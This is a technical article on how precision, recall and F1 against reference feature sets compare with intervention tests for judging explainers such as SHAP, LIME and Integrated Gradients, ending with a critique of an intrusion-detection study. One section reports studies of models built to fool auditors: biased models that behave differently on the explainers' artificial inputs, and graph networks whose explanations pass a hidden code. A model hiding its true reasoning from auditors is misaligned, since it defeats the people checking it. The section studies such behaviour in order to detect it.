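Choosing the smallest set, as *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) does for linear models, doesn't solve this problem, because there can be more than one. The majority model has three. When the sets differ in size, the larger set is still a valid explanation. *ExplAIner* (2026) includes an input with the minimal sufficient sets {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Scored against the smaller set, the larger one has a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.5.

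Two valid explanations may even share no features. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) shows an image that a classifier labels correctly from one region alone, and also from the rest of the image without that region. If one of these were the reference set and the other were the top-k list, recall would be 0. Biecek and Samek reject the idea of a single true explanation partly because several explanations can be equally valid.

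### Explainers that aim at something else

A mismatch can also arise because SHAP is not designed to find minimal sufficient sets. Camburu and colleagues show this with a model that scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", 0.7 if it contains "nice" but not "very good", 0.6 if it contains "good" but neither of those phrases, and 0 otherwise.

One review says the film was nice and, in fact, very good, so the model returns 0.9. The minimal sufficient set is {"very", "good"}. The exact SHAP scores are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" ranks above "very" because SHAP averages each word's contribution over all the orders in which the words could be revealed. "Nice" adds 0.7 on its own, while "very" adds nothing without "good".

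With k = 2, SHAP's list is therefore {"good", "nice"}, which has a recall of 0.5 against the minimal sufficient set. The recall correctly indicates that the list is not sufficient, since the model would return only 0.7 for those two words. It does not show that SHAP made an error, because SHAP's scores are exactly what its definition requires. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) acknowledges that its own test might penalise an explainer for this ranking, and recommends the test only to people who want to know which features mattered in the full input.

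Neither a minimal sufficient set nor a SHAP explanation is always more complete than the other. In the beer review, the minimal sufficient set contains only "amazing" and "appearance", because the smell and the taste cancel out. SHAP gives all the aspects some credit, but its scores don't show that two of them cancel. Camburu and colleagues suggest that reading both explanations together may help people understand the model better.

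### Union, intersection or best match

An evaluator who knows all the minimal sufficient sets can use them as a reference in several ways. Their union contains every relevant feature, and their intersection contains only the necessary ones. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) use the best match, comparing the explanation with each valid reference and keeping the highest score. In one of their datasets, a carbon ring with either of two chemical groups is a valid reason to classify a molecule as likely to cause mutations, so an explainer gets full credit for finding the ring with either group.

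The table gives precision and recall for two sufficient lists, {x1, x3} for the majority model and {exam, work experience} for Greg.

| Reference | Majority: precision | Majority: recall | Greg: precision | Greg: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other minimal sufficient set | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Union | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Intersection | 0.00 | undefined | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Best match | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

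Measured against the union, recall is the share of the relevant features that the explainer listed. It does not show whether the list is sufficient. For Greg, {applied before, work experience} also has a recall of 0.67, but those two facts would not have got him in without the exam. Even a recall of 1 does not make the explanation exhaustive. A list of the exam, the earlier application and the work experience doesn't show that Greg needed the exam and only one of the other two. Similarly, the OR and AND models have the same union, {x1, x2}, although either feature is enough in the OR model and both are needed in the AND model.

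When recall is measured against the intersection, a score of 1 means that the list includes every feature that could have reversed the prediction by changing alone. A list containing only the exam scores 1 for Greg, but the exam is not sufficient for his prediction. Recall is undefined when no feature is necessary, as in the majority and OR models, because the intersection is then empty.

With the best match, a recall of 1 means that the list contains at least one whole minimal sufficient set, so the list is sufficient. This is the closest that recall comes to measuring sufficiency. But a recall of 1 is easier to reach when there are more valid sets. In the majority model, every list of two features scores 1, so the score cannot distinguish a good explainer from a random one. Evaluators who use the best match should therefore also score random lists as a baseline.

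Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, measured how much these references differ. They trained decision trees on 90 datasets and analysed up to 100 predictions from each tree. The features are yes/no conditions, such as whether a number exceeds a threshold. The table gives medians for three datasets. Its last column divides the size of one minimal sufficient set by the number of relevant features, as a rough estimate of that set's recall against the union.

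| Task | Size of one minimal sufficient set | Necessary features | Relevant features | Number of minimal sufficient sets | Approximate recall against the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending (COMPAS) | 6 | 3 | 16 | 16 | 0.38 |
| Detecting spam | 15 | 9 | 68 | 15,712 | 0.22 |
| Telling a handwritten 3 from an 8 | 19 | 8 | 93.5 | 14,849,376 | 0.20 |

A list that is guaranteed to determine the prediction could therefore have a recall of about 0.2, while the same list would have a recall of 1 against the intersection or the best match. A published recall means little unless the evaluator names the reference.

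Audemard and colleagues also suggest a graded measure, the share of all minimal sufficient sets that contain a feature. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) recommends the same measure under the name "formal feature attribution". For Greg, the share is 1 for the exam and 0.5 each for the earlier application and the work experience. With these shares as weights, {exam, work experience} has a recall of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, while {applied before, work experience} has 1 / 2 = 0.5. Weighted recall at least ranks the sufficient list higher, which unweighted recall does not.

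Computing these references can be hard. One image of a handwritten digit had more than 482 billion minimal sufficient sets, too many to compare with a list one by one. But the evaluator can find out whether a list contains one of them just by checking whether the listed values fix the prediction. For decision trees, Audemard and colleagues can also compute the union and intersection of the sets quickly without listing them. Huang and colleagues prove that identifying relevant features is NP-hard even for some fairly simple classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case.

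Kelly and Chockler consider the logic-based methods unsuitable for image classifiers and test sufficiency by masking the rest of the image, which gives a weaker guarantee. In their ladybug example, a small set of pixels was enough to produce the correct label when everything else was masked, but revealing a few more pixels changed the label to newt. Under this test, a longer list of features can contain a sufficient set without being sufficient itself.

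### Omissions that the reference set shares

Suppose the bank's model also relies on the applicant's marital status, but neither the reference set nor the explainer's list includes it. Recall is still 3 / 4, because a feature outside the reference set affects neither the number of hits nor r. If the evaluator added marital status to the reference set, recall would fall to 3 / 5. With the original reference set, an explainer that listed marital status instead of postcode would get the same precision and recall.

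The rules for making a reference set can create such gaps. In one *ERASER* dataset, the model reads pairs of sentences and has to decide whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. DeYoung and colleagues report that when the answer was "neither", annotators could mark words only in the second sentence. An explainer that ignored the first sentence could therefore have a recall of 1 on these pairs, even if the model had compared the two sentences. DeYoung and colleagues still class the dataset's annotations as more or less comprehensive.

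A recall of 1 doesn't show that the list covers everything the model used, even when annotators marked all the evidence, because the model may have relied on something that no annotator regarded as evidence.

### When recall is informative

Recall is a good measure of completeness if the evaluator knows that the reference set includes every feature the prediction depended on, if those features contribute about equally, and if none is redundant given the others. Every reference feature is then necessary, so the prediction has only one minimal sufficient set. The union, the intersection and the best match are therefore the same set, and a recall of 1 shows coverage, sufficiency and exhaustiveness.

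The AND and XOR models meet all three conditions. For either model, a recall below 1 shows that the list is not sufficient. It does not show how much information about the output the list lacks, because a list with a recall of 0.5 gives some information about the output of AND but none about the output of XOR.

Real data are most likely to break the condition on redundancy. Sengupta and colleagues show that as one feature becomes an exact copy of another, the information each adds to the other falls to zero. An evaluator who included only features with unique information would therefore leave both copies out of the reference set. Including every feature related to the output would put both copies in and halve the recall of an explainer that named only one. Sengupta and colleagues point out that choosing one copy to represent the pair requires a further rule or knowledge from outside the data.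 Counting the pair as a single reference feature avoids the choice.

Planted features can meet the conditions, but the evaluator has to design them carefully. In some of the tests by Bastings and colleagues, a class word counted only if a companion word was also present. A network that had learned this rule needed both words, so an explainer that found only one had missed a word the network needed. In the simpler beer-review test by Zhou and colleagues, every article in a review indicated the same label, so one article was enough to identify it, but the reference set contained them all. An explainer that listed one article from a review with twenty would have had a recall of 0.05, even if the network had needed only that one.

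## Do these scores agree with tests that change the model's input?

Precision, recall and F1 require a reference set, whereas intervention tests instead require further runs of the model. The two kinds of score often rank explanations in different orders, so evaluators can't simply use whichever is easier to calculate. Which one to believe depends on why they disagree.

### The main intervention tests

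Let s(x) be the model's output for the class it predicted on input x, such as the probability the bank's model gives to refusal. In *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues gave formulas for the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests described earlier:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the listed features)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(the listed features alone)

Suppose the probability of refusal is 0.90. Replacing the five listed features with average values lowers it to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. Keeping those five and replacing the other 15 lowers it only to 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. A good list has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the list is sufficient.

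Both tests treat the list as a set, as precision and recall do. Insertion and deletion curves also depend on its order. To compute a deletion curve, the evaluator removes the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and averages the drops in output. Suppose the output starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 as the evaluator removes three features. The drops are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.57. If another explainer swaps the first two features, the output might fall to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and the mean drop would be 0.47 for the same three features. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input, restores the features in order and averages the output.

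For tables of data, evaluators often change features at random instead of removing them, and measure two prediction gaps:

PGI = mean of |s(x) − s(x with the listed features changed)|

PGU = mean of |s(x) − s(x with unlisted features changed)|

A good list has a high PGI and a low PGU. PGI uses absolute values, so a feature counts equally whether changing it raises or lowers the output.

Two more tests check the sizes of the explainer's scores. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of N features and measures how well the sum of their scores correlates with the change in output.

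### Why necessity and sufficiency are not precision and recall

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the input alters the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does. A longer explanation tends to be more sufficient but less necessary, just as a longer list tends to have higher recall but lower precision.

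The usual tests remove or keep the whole list at once, so they don't behave this way. The table applies them to the OR, AND and XOR models from the previous section and to a model that copies x1 and ignores nine other inputs. Removing an input means setting it to 0. The best sufficiency score is 0.

| Model and input | List | Precision | Recall | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
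| OR, (1, 1) | x1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| AND, (1, 1) | x1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR, (1, 0) | x1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy of x1, all inputs 1 | x1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy of x1, all inputs 1 | all ten inputs | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

The first three lists have the same precision and recall but different test results. The OR list passes only the sufficiency test, and the AND list passes only the necessity test. The XOR list passes both, but only because x2 was already 0, so removing it by setting it to 0 changed nothing. If removal meant setting x2 to 1, the XOR list would fail the sufficiency test.

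The intervention tests differ most from precision in the last two rows, where adding nine irrelevant inputs to the list lowers precision from 1 to 0.10 but both tests still give perfect results. Azzolin and colleagues prove a similar result for graph neural networks, which make predictions about items joined by links called edges. They show that three common tests of necessity don't depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains.

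They address this by deleting a fixed number of randomly chosen edges from the explanation. If only one edge matters and the test deletes one, the chance of deleting the edge that matters is 1/2 in an explanation of two edges but 1/10 in an explanation of ten. This penalty on longer explanations disappears if the number deleted grows with the explanation. In one experiment, when explanations were lengthened from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the new necessity score fell from 54 to 34, while an older one rose only from 18 to 21.

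### Harmonic means that imitate F1

Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, combine necessity and sufficiency in what they call the characterization score, and compare it to the way F1 combines precision and recall. Let a be the share of predictions that change when the evaluator removes the explanation, and b the share that stay the same when the evaluator keeps only the explanation. With equal weights:

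characterization score = 2ab / (a + b)

Azzolin and colleagues also use a harmonic mean, after converting each quantity to a scale from 0 to 1.

Like F1, the characterization score stays close to the lower of its two parts, sufficiency and necessity. An explainer with a sufficiency of 0.95 and a necessity of 0.20 would score only 0.33. This matters because Amara and colleagues found that most of the 12 explainers they tested gave sufficient explanations, but only three had a necessity above 0.6 in any setting.

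The resemblance to F1 is limited. For the copying model, the list of all ten inputs has an F1 of 0.18 but a characterization score of 1. The characterization score can also hide differences between predictions, because a and b are shares of a whole dataset. If half the explanations are only necessary and the other half are only sufficient, the score is 0.5 even though no explanation is both.

In *GraphFramEx*, F1 and the characterization score, which is based on intervention tests, agreed about the best explainer on synthetic graphs with planted shapes. PageRank, which scores edges by their position in the graph, had the highest F1 against those shapes and the best characterization score. Saliency, a gradient method, had one of the lowest F1 scores. On ten real datasets, saliency had the highest characterization score and PageRank did poorly. This change in ranking came from the data rather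 than from a disagreement between the scores, and Amara and colleagues conclude that these synthetic graphs are a poor guide to real ones.

### Precision in Anchors

Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, explains a prediction with a rule. A rule for a refused loan might be "at least three late payments and an income below £20,000". Its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction:

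rule precision = P(model(z) = model(x), given that z satisfies the rule)

If 200 of 1,000 applicants satisfy the rule and the model refuses 190 of those 200, the rule's precision is 0.95. Precision has its usual meaning for a classifier here because the items counted are predictions. The rule acts as a classifier that marks applicants as "refused", and the model's decisions are the labels. The ten applicants who satisfy the rule but whom the model accepts are false positives.

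Anchors also reports coverage, the share of inputs to which the rule applies, which is 0.20 here. Recall is the share of the model's refusals that the rule covers. If the model refuses 400 applicants in all, the rule's recall is 190 / 400, or 0.475. The refusals it doesn't cover aren't a fault in the explanation, because the model may have refused those applicants for different reasons. Adding an irrelevant condition to the rule would reduce its coverage but leave its precision about the same, so coverage can reveal irrelevant conditions that the usual necessity tests miss.

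Feature-level precision and rule precision can differ for the same explanation. A rule that fixes x1 has a rule precision of 1 for the OR model but 0.5 for AND and XOR, although feature-level precision is 1 for all three. A rule with a precision of 1 over every possible input is logically sufficient in the sense described in the previous section. In practice, Anchors estimates rule precision from altered copies of the input, so the result depends on how it generates those copies.

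### A network whose features are known

When an F1 score and an intervention test disagree, the evaluator usually can't tell which is wrong. Zhang and colleagues made it possible to tell by setting a network's weights by hand, so they knew in advance which pixels it used. They didn't know this for the network they trained.

The images contain patches of different colours on a plain background, and the network must identify the colour that covers the most pixels. For each colour, three small circuits check a pixel's red, green and blue values and output 1 for an exact match. The network adds the three outputs, subtracts 2 and sets negative results to 0, so the result is 1 only if all three values match. It then counts the pixels of each colour and turns the counts into probabilities. Every pixel in the patches affects the prediction, because pixels of the predicted colour raise its probability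 and pixels of the other colours lower it.

Zhang and colleagues calculated F1 from soft precision and soft recall and set 0.5 as the pass mark. DeepSHAP passed when they ignored the signs of its scores, but failed both when they compared its positive scores with the pixels that counted for the prediction and when they compared its negative scores with those that counted against it. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey. A pass shows only that an explainer worked on this network, while a fail is enough to show that, with those settings, it can't be relied on for every network of this type.

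For two versions of the network, they then ranked the explainers by F1 on the positive pixels and compared this ranking with those from three intervention tests. One version ignores any colour it was not designed to detect. In the other, unfamiliar colours activate extra channels with random connections to the counting stage, so these colours change the output unpredictably. Trained networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs too. The table shows the rank correlations with the F1 ranking.

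| Response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

When the model responded unpredictably to altered inputs, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the F1 ranking. The reference was correct by construction, so the error was in the intervention tests. Altering a pixel could change the output merely because the new colour was unfamiliar, and the tests counted this as evidence that the original pixel mattered.

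Even without this effect, the insertion correlation was only 0.42. Part of the remaining disagreement may come from how the metrics are defined. Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels, while soft recall also penalises uneven pixel scores, so an explainer that ranks the pixels well could do better on insertion and deletion than on F1.

### Repairs for unfamiliar inputs

A photograph with black squares in it is also unfamiliar to most image classifiers. An earlier remedy, ROAR, removes each explainer's top features from the training data and retrains the model. But the shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class, and the evaluator has to retrain the model for every explainer.

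In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tune one copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing. During the test, they remove a random part of the explanation from the input, but never more than was missing during fine-tuning. To check the method, they took explanations from established explainers and replaced more and more of each one with random noise. More noise should make an explanation worse, so they knew how the method should rank them.

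The table shows how well four tests recovered that order by removing the most important features. R-Fidelity removes random parts of the explanation but does not fine-tune the model. The signs are reversed from the paper, so 1 means the correct order and −1 means the opposite order.

| Data and original explainer | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
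| CIFAR-100 images, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet images, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet images, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR ranked noisy explanations above clean ones. This may be because random noise scatters holes across the image, which could disrupt a network more than one compact hole does. On both image datasets, all four tests ranked the explanations correctly when they removed the least important features first. An evaluator could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which end of the ranking they remove first.

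On the film reviews, plain removal worked perfectly. Zheng and colleagues recommend simple tests for models that handle missing features well, as many text models do, and fine-tuning for those that don't. However, fine-tuning means testing a changed copy of the model, which may not use exactly the same features as the original.

### Models that hide what they use

Someone can hide which features a model uses by making it behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Rawal and colleagues used an existing attack to build ten such models from three datasets, one on lending and two on criminal justice. On real inputs, each model uses only one protected feature and favours men or white people. On artificial inputs like those that LIME or SHAP generates, it uses harmless features instead, so the explainer reports those.

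They wrote competing explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature as the most important and others naming a harmless decoy. A good test should rate the first kind better. PGI failed to do so for three of the ten models. PGU failed for seven, although for two of those it got one of two comparisons right.

The count of three failures understates how poorly PGI did. On all four models trained on COMPAS, the reoffending data, PGI gave explanations naming another, unrelated feature a higher average score than those naming the protected feature. Two of these models still counted as successes because the test compared the protected feature only with the decoys.

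Rawal and colleagues' own test, AXE, made no errors. For each prediction, it finds the real cases that are most similar on the listed features alone and checks whether the model's predictions for those cases match that prediction. AXE recovered at least 95% of the predictions from the protected feature and at most 77% from a decoy. It uses only real cases, so the models' special behaviour on artificial inputs does not affect it.

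However, AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. If an applicant's postcode were an exact stand-in for race, AXE would give both features the same score, even if the model used only one of them. Changing each feature separately could show which one the model uses, as long as the model behaved normally on the altered inputs.

F1 would have given the right answer for all ten models if the reference set had contained only the protected feature. But an auditor would choose that set only after finding out what the models did.

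### Graph networks that pass on a code

Self-explaining graph networks have one part that selects a piece of the graph as the explanation and another that makes the prediction from that piece alone. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the explanation can still be unfaithful.

In their example, a graph contains red and blue nodes, and the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the answer. The first part of the model can count the red and blue nodes, then select violet if there are more blue nodes and green otherwise. The second part can then predict the answer perfectly from the selected node's color, but the explanations never include the red and blue nodes that determined the prediction.

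A sufficiency test can miss this. Suppose red nodes outnumber blue nodes, so the explanation is the green node. If the evaluator keeps only that node, red and blue are tied at zero. The first part treats this tie like a red majority and selects green again, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation passes.

The researchers trained three types of network to give such explanations and measured how many of the explanations each test rejected. An ideal test would reject all of them. The ranges in the table cover the three types of network.

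| Data | Keep only the explanation | Remove the explanation | Swap in the rest of another graph | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12–32% | 15–27% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
| Handwritten digits | 65–93% | 38–58% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 21–70% | 4–5% | 99% | 94–97% |
| Film reviews | 8–51% | 9–44% | 7–14% | 49–62% |

EST, their own test, adds different parts of the graph back to the explanation, up to 50 times, and rejects the explanation if the prediction ever changes. It was the most consistent of the tests but missed about half of the false explanations on two datasets. It may also reject a faithful explanation when one of the enlarged graphs is unlike those the network was trained on, and it does not detect irrelevant parts added to an explanation.

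Agreement with a reference set does not show that an explanation is faithful either. The same researchers trained networks to produce explanations close to those people would choose while relying on features the explanations left out. Such explanations have high F1 scores but are unfaithful.

### Valid tests can still disagree

Disagreement can also arise without unfamiliar inputs or deception. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a model with four yes/no features for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each give the best score to a different explanation. The output is 20 when all four features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

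The table gives their results for three explanations. The last column adds the F1 of each explanation's top two features against a reference set of features 1 and 2, which have the largest individual effects.

| Scores for features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 1.00 |
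| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 0.00 |

F1 ranks the explanations in the same order as infidelity and in exactly the opposite order to comprehensiveness. All the calculations are correct, but the features interact, so the effect of removing two together differs from the sum of their individual effects. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone has little effect, but removing both lowers the output by 19. If the reference set contained all four features because each affects the output, all three lists would have an F1 of 0.67.

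Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation should describe the model accurately, but a list of features is ambiguous. It could mean that the prediction depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it. Choosing a test means choosing which of these claims to check, which altered inputs to try and how to combine the results. The evaluator has to justify those choices by the purpose of the explanation.

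They illustrate this with the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, split the joint effect equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either missed payments or enquiries.

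Changing features one at a time would instead put credit history and credit use first. Comprehensiveness for two features would be highest for a third list, missed payments plus either of the interacting factors, which together lower the score by 7. A notice meant to divide responsibility for the refusal may therefore need a different list from one meant to help the applicant find a damaging error. An F1 score against one of these lists can't show which purpose the notice should serve.

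### Interpreting the two scores together

In the chest X-ray example, removing the diseased patches would leave the output unchanged, even though an explanation that selects them has an F1 of 1. Removing the metal marker's patches would change the output sharply, although selecting them gives an F1 of 0. When F1 is low but removing the selected features changes the output sharply, the evaluator should therefore examine the model and the reference before blaming the explainer.

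The evaluator should first remove the same number of features at random. If the output falls as much, the drop may only reflect damaged inputs. This comparison matters in practice because Rawal and colleagues found that a random explainer ranked particularly well on the two prediction-gap tests.

A high F1 with little response to removal has two common explanations. The model may not have used the listed features, or other features may have replaced them, as x2 replaces x1 in the OR model. Keeping only the listed features helps to separate these cases. If they can replace the others, the prediction should stay the same. If the model did not use them, the prediction will usually change, unless the replacement values happen to favour the same class. When both F1 and the response to removal are low, the explainer is more likely to be at fault, but the evaluator should still make the same check.

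A high F1 combined with a strong effect from removal is good evidence that the model responds to at least some of the expected features. F1 also helps to rule out a list padded with irrelevant features, which removal tests don't detect. A feature missing from both the list and the reference set doesn't affect F1, but the sufficiency test can reveal it. The evidence is stronger if the reference set didn't come from the intervention test. If the evaluator chose the reference features by removing them and watching the output fall, a second removal test will often repeat the first result, including any error caused by unfamiliar inputs.

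## What can be concluded from a published table of these scores?

Most readers of a table of precision, recall and F1 scores can't rerun the models, so they have to judge the scores from the published information. For example, the main table in the intrusion-detection study by Alquliti and colleagues gives the three scores for three detectors at four values of k. The paper omits several quantities needed to interpret the scores, but a reader can work some of them out.

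### Design and results

Alquliti and colleagues trained the three detectors on CICIDS2017, a public benchmark of harmless and malicious network traffic, after removing records from the larger classes to balance the data. The detectors were a random forest, which combines many decision trees; a deep neural network; and CNN-BiLSTM, a neural network designed to pick up local patterns and patterns over time. The researchers used SHAP to explain all three detectors.

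The reference sets were built by matching each attack type to the techniques listed for it in MITRE ATT&CK, then choosing features that correspond to D3FEND's recommendations for detecting those techniques. ATT&CK's detection advice and real-world examples also informed the choice. Denial of service has ten reference features, one of the largest sets, while port scans have only a few.

| k | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
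|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Random forest | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 5 | Deep network | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 5 | CNN-BiLSTM | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 10 | Random forest | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 10 | Deep network | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | CNN-BiLSTM | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 20 | Random forest | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 20 | Deep network | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 20 | CNN-BiLSTM | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
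| 40 | Random forest | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 40 | Deep network | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 40 | CNN-BiLSTM | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.32 |

Multiplying precision by k gives the average number of expected features in a top-k list. At k = 5, this is 1.5 for the deep network, 0.85 for the CNN-BiLSTM and 0.45 for the random forest. The deep network leads up to k = 20, but the CNN-BiLSTM overtakes it at k = 40. The CNN-BiLSTM's recall rises from 0.35 to 0.82 between those two cutoffs, so almost half of the expected features are in places 21 to 40 of its rankings, where few analysts would look.

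### Three detectors, one explainer

SHAP produced every list, so the table doesn't compare explainers, and the detectors might have ranked differently with another one. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to the same deep network on another traffic dataset and found a rank correlation of −0.14 between the two explainers (*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, 2026). On CICIDS2017 they compared 12 combinations of detector and explainer, and the average overlap between two top-five lists was only 0.17.

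Some of the differences between the detectors may also come from SHAP. Sarpong and Commey note that SHAP has a fast, exact algorithm for models built from decision trees but has to approximate for neural networks. Alquliti and colleagues don't say which version they used for each detector or what baseline they compared the records with.

To compare explainers, an evaluator has to keep the model fixed. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, using real alerts from the security centre of Tallinn University of Technology. They trained one network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, and the centre's analysts named the five features they considered most important. The table shows the average share of those five that each explainer ranked at the top, over 2,000 alerts.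 It also gives the results of an intervention test, which replaces random groups of features and measures how well the explainer's scores correlate with the change in the network's output.

| Explainer | Recall of the analysts' features | Correlation with changes in output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| SHAP | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 |

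The explainers rank in the same order on both measures, with DeepLIFT well ahead. DeepLIFT also ranks first in a second test of the model's responses, but Integrated Gradients ranks second and LIME last. The case for DeepLIFT on this network is therefore fairly strong, while the order of the other three depends on the test. The intervention tests are better evidence of faithfulness than the agreement with analysts, which Kalakoti and colleagues say validates the explainers. Alquliti and colleagues report no intervention tests.

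### How many hits would a random list get?

The chance level of recall is k / d, but Alquliti and colleagues don't give d, the number of input features. They adapted the random forest and the deep network from earlier work by Arreche, Guntur and Abdallah, who count 78 features in CICIDS2017 in *XAI-based Feature Selection for Improved Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024). A survey, *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (2022), also gives 78 for the full dataset as used in another study.

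The code for *XAI-IDS*, the framework the two detectors came from, can also train models on just the 15 most important features. Alquliti and colleagues can't have used that version, since their lists have up to 40 features. d can't be 40 either, because every detector would then have listed all the features at k = 40 and had the same scores. d is most likely 78, which gives the chance levels below. The last three columns show each detector's recall minus chance.

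| k | Chance recall | Random forest | Deep network | CNN-BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| 10 | 0.13 | −0.07 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| 20 | 0.26 | −0.01 | +0.18 | +0.09 |
| 40 | 0.51 | +0.12 | +0.19 | +0.31 |

The random forest's recall rises from 0.04 at k = 5 to 0.25 at k = 20, but a random list would score slightly higher at each of these cutoffs. Its recall of 0.63 at k = 40 is higher than the deep network's recall at any cutoff up to k = 20, but most of it is due to the length of the list. The deep network's recall of 0.18 at k = 5 is more impressive because it is nearly three times the chance level.

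### Attack types without reference features

Alquliti and colleagues don't say whether their averages include the zeros they plot for infiltration and bot, the two of the six attack types without reference features. If both counted as zero, the average recall could not exceed 4 / 6, or 0.67, even if SHAP found every reference feature of the other four. At k = 40, the average recall is 0.70 for the deep network and 0.82 for the CNN-BiLSTM, so these averages must leave out at least one of the two attack types, and presumably both.

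The rule also changes the chance level. With both zeros included, a random list of 20 features would have an average recall of 0.17 instead of 0.26. The random forest's 0.25 would then be well above chance, although its lists would be no better.

Precision for a class with an empty reference set is still defined and equals 0, so an evaluator might leave the empty classes out of the recall average but keep them in the precision average. That probably did not happen here. The CNN-BiLSTM's precision at k = 40 is 0.20, an average of 8 hits per list. If two classes had no hits, the other four would need to average 12, but the denial-of-service set has only ten features.

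The same figure gives a minimum for the chance level of precision. If the CNN-BiLSTM's lists contain about 8 hits on average, the reference sets must have at least that many features on average. With d = 78, a random list would have a precision of about 0.10 or more. The random forest's precision is between 0.07 and 0.11 at every k.

With only four attack types left, chance could account for more of the differences between detectors than the number of traffic records suggests. An attack tool may generate thousands of similar records, for which SHAP returns nearly the same list. If every record of an attack type gave the same list, each detector's score at k = 5 would depend on four lists. The deep network's four lists would contain 6 hits in total, the CNN-BiLSTM's 3 or 4, and the random forest's about 2. If every reference set had ten features, four random lists would contain at least 6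 hits about 3% of the time and at least 3 hits about 49% of the time. Only the deep network would then be clearly better than chance. The evidence is stronger if the lists vary a lot between records, but the paper doesn't report how much they vary.

### Only correct detections count

Because Alquliti and colleagues score only correct detections, each detector's averages cover a different set of records. If one detector recognises all 100 web attacks in a test and another recognises only the 50 most typical ones, the second detector's average covers only those 50. The paper doesn't give the detectors' accuracy on the balanced data or the number of records behind each average, so readers can't tell how much this affects the comparison.

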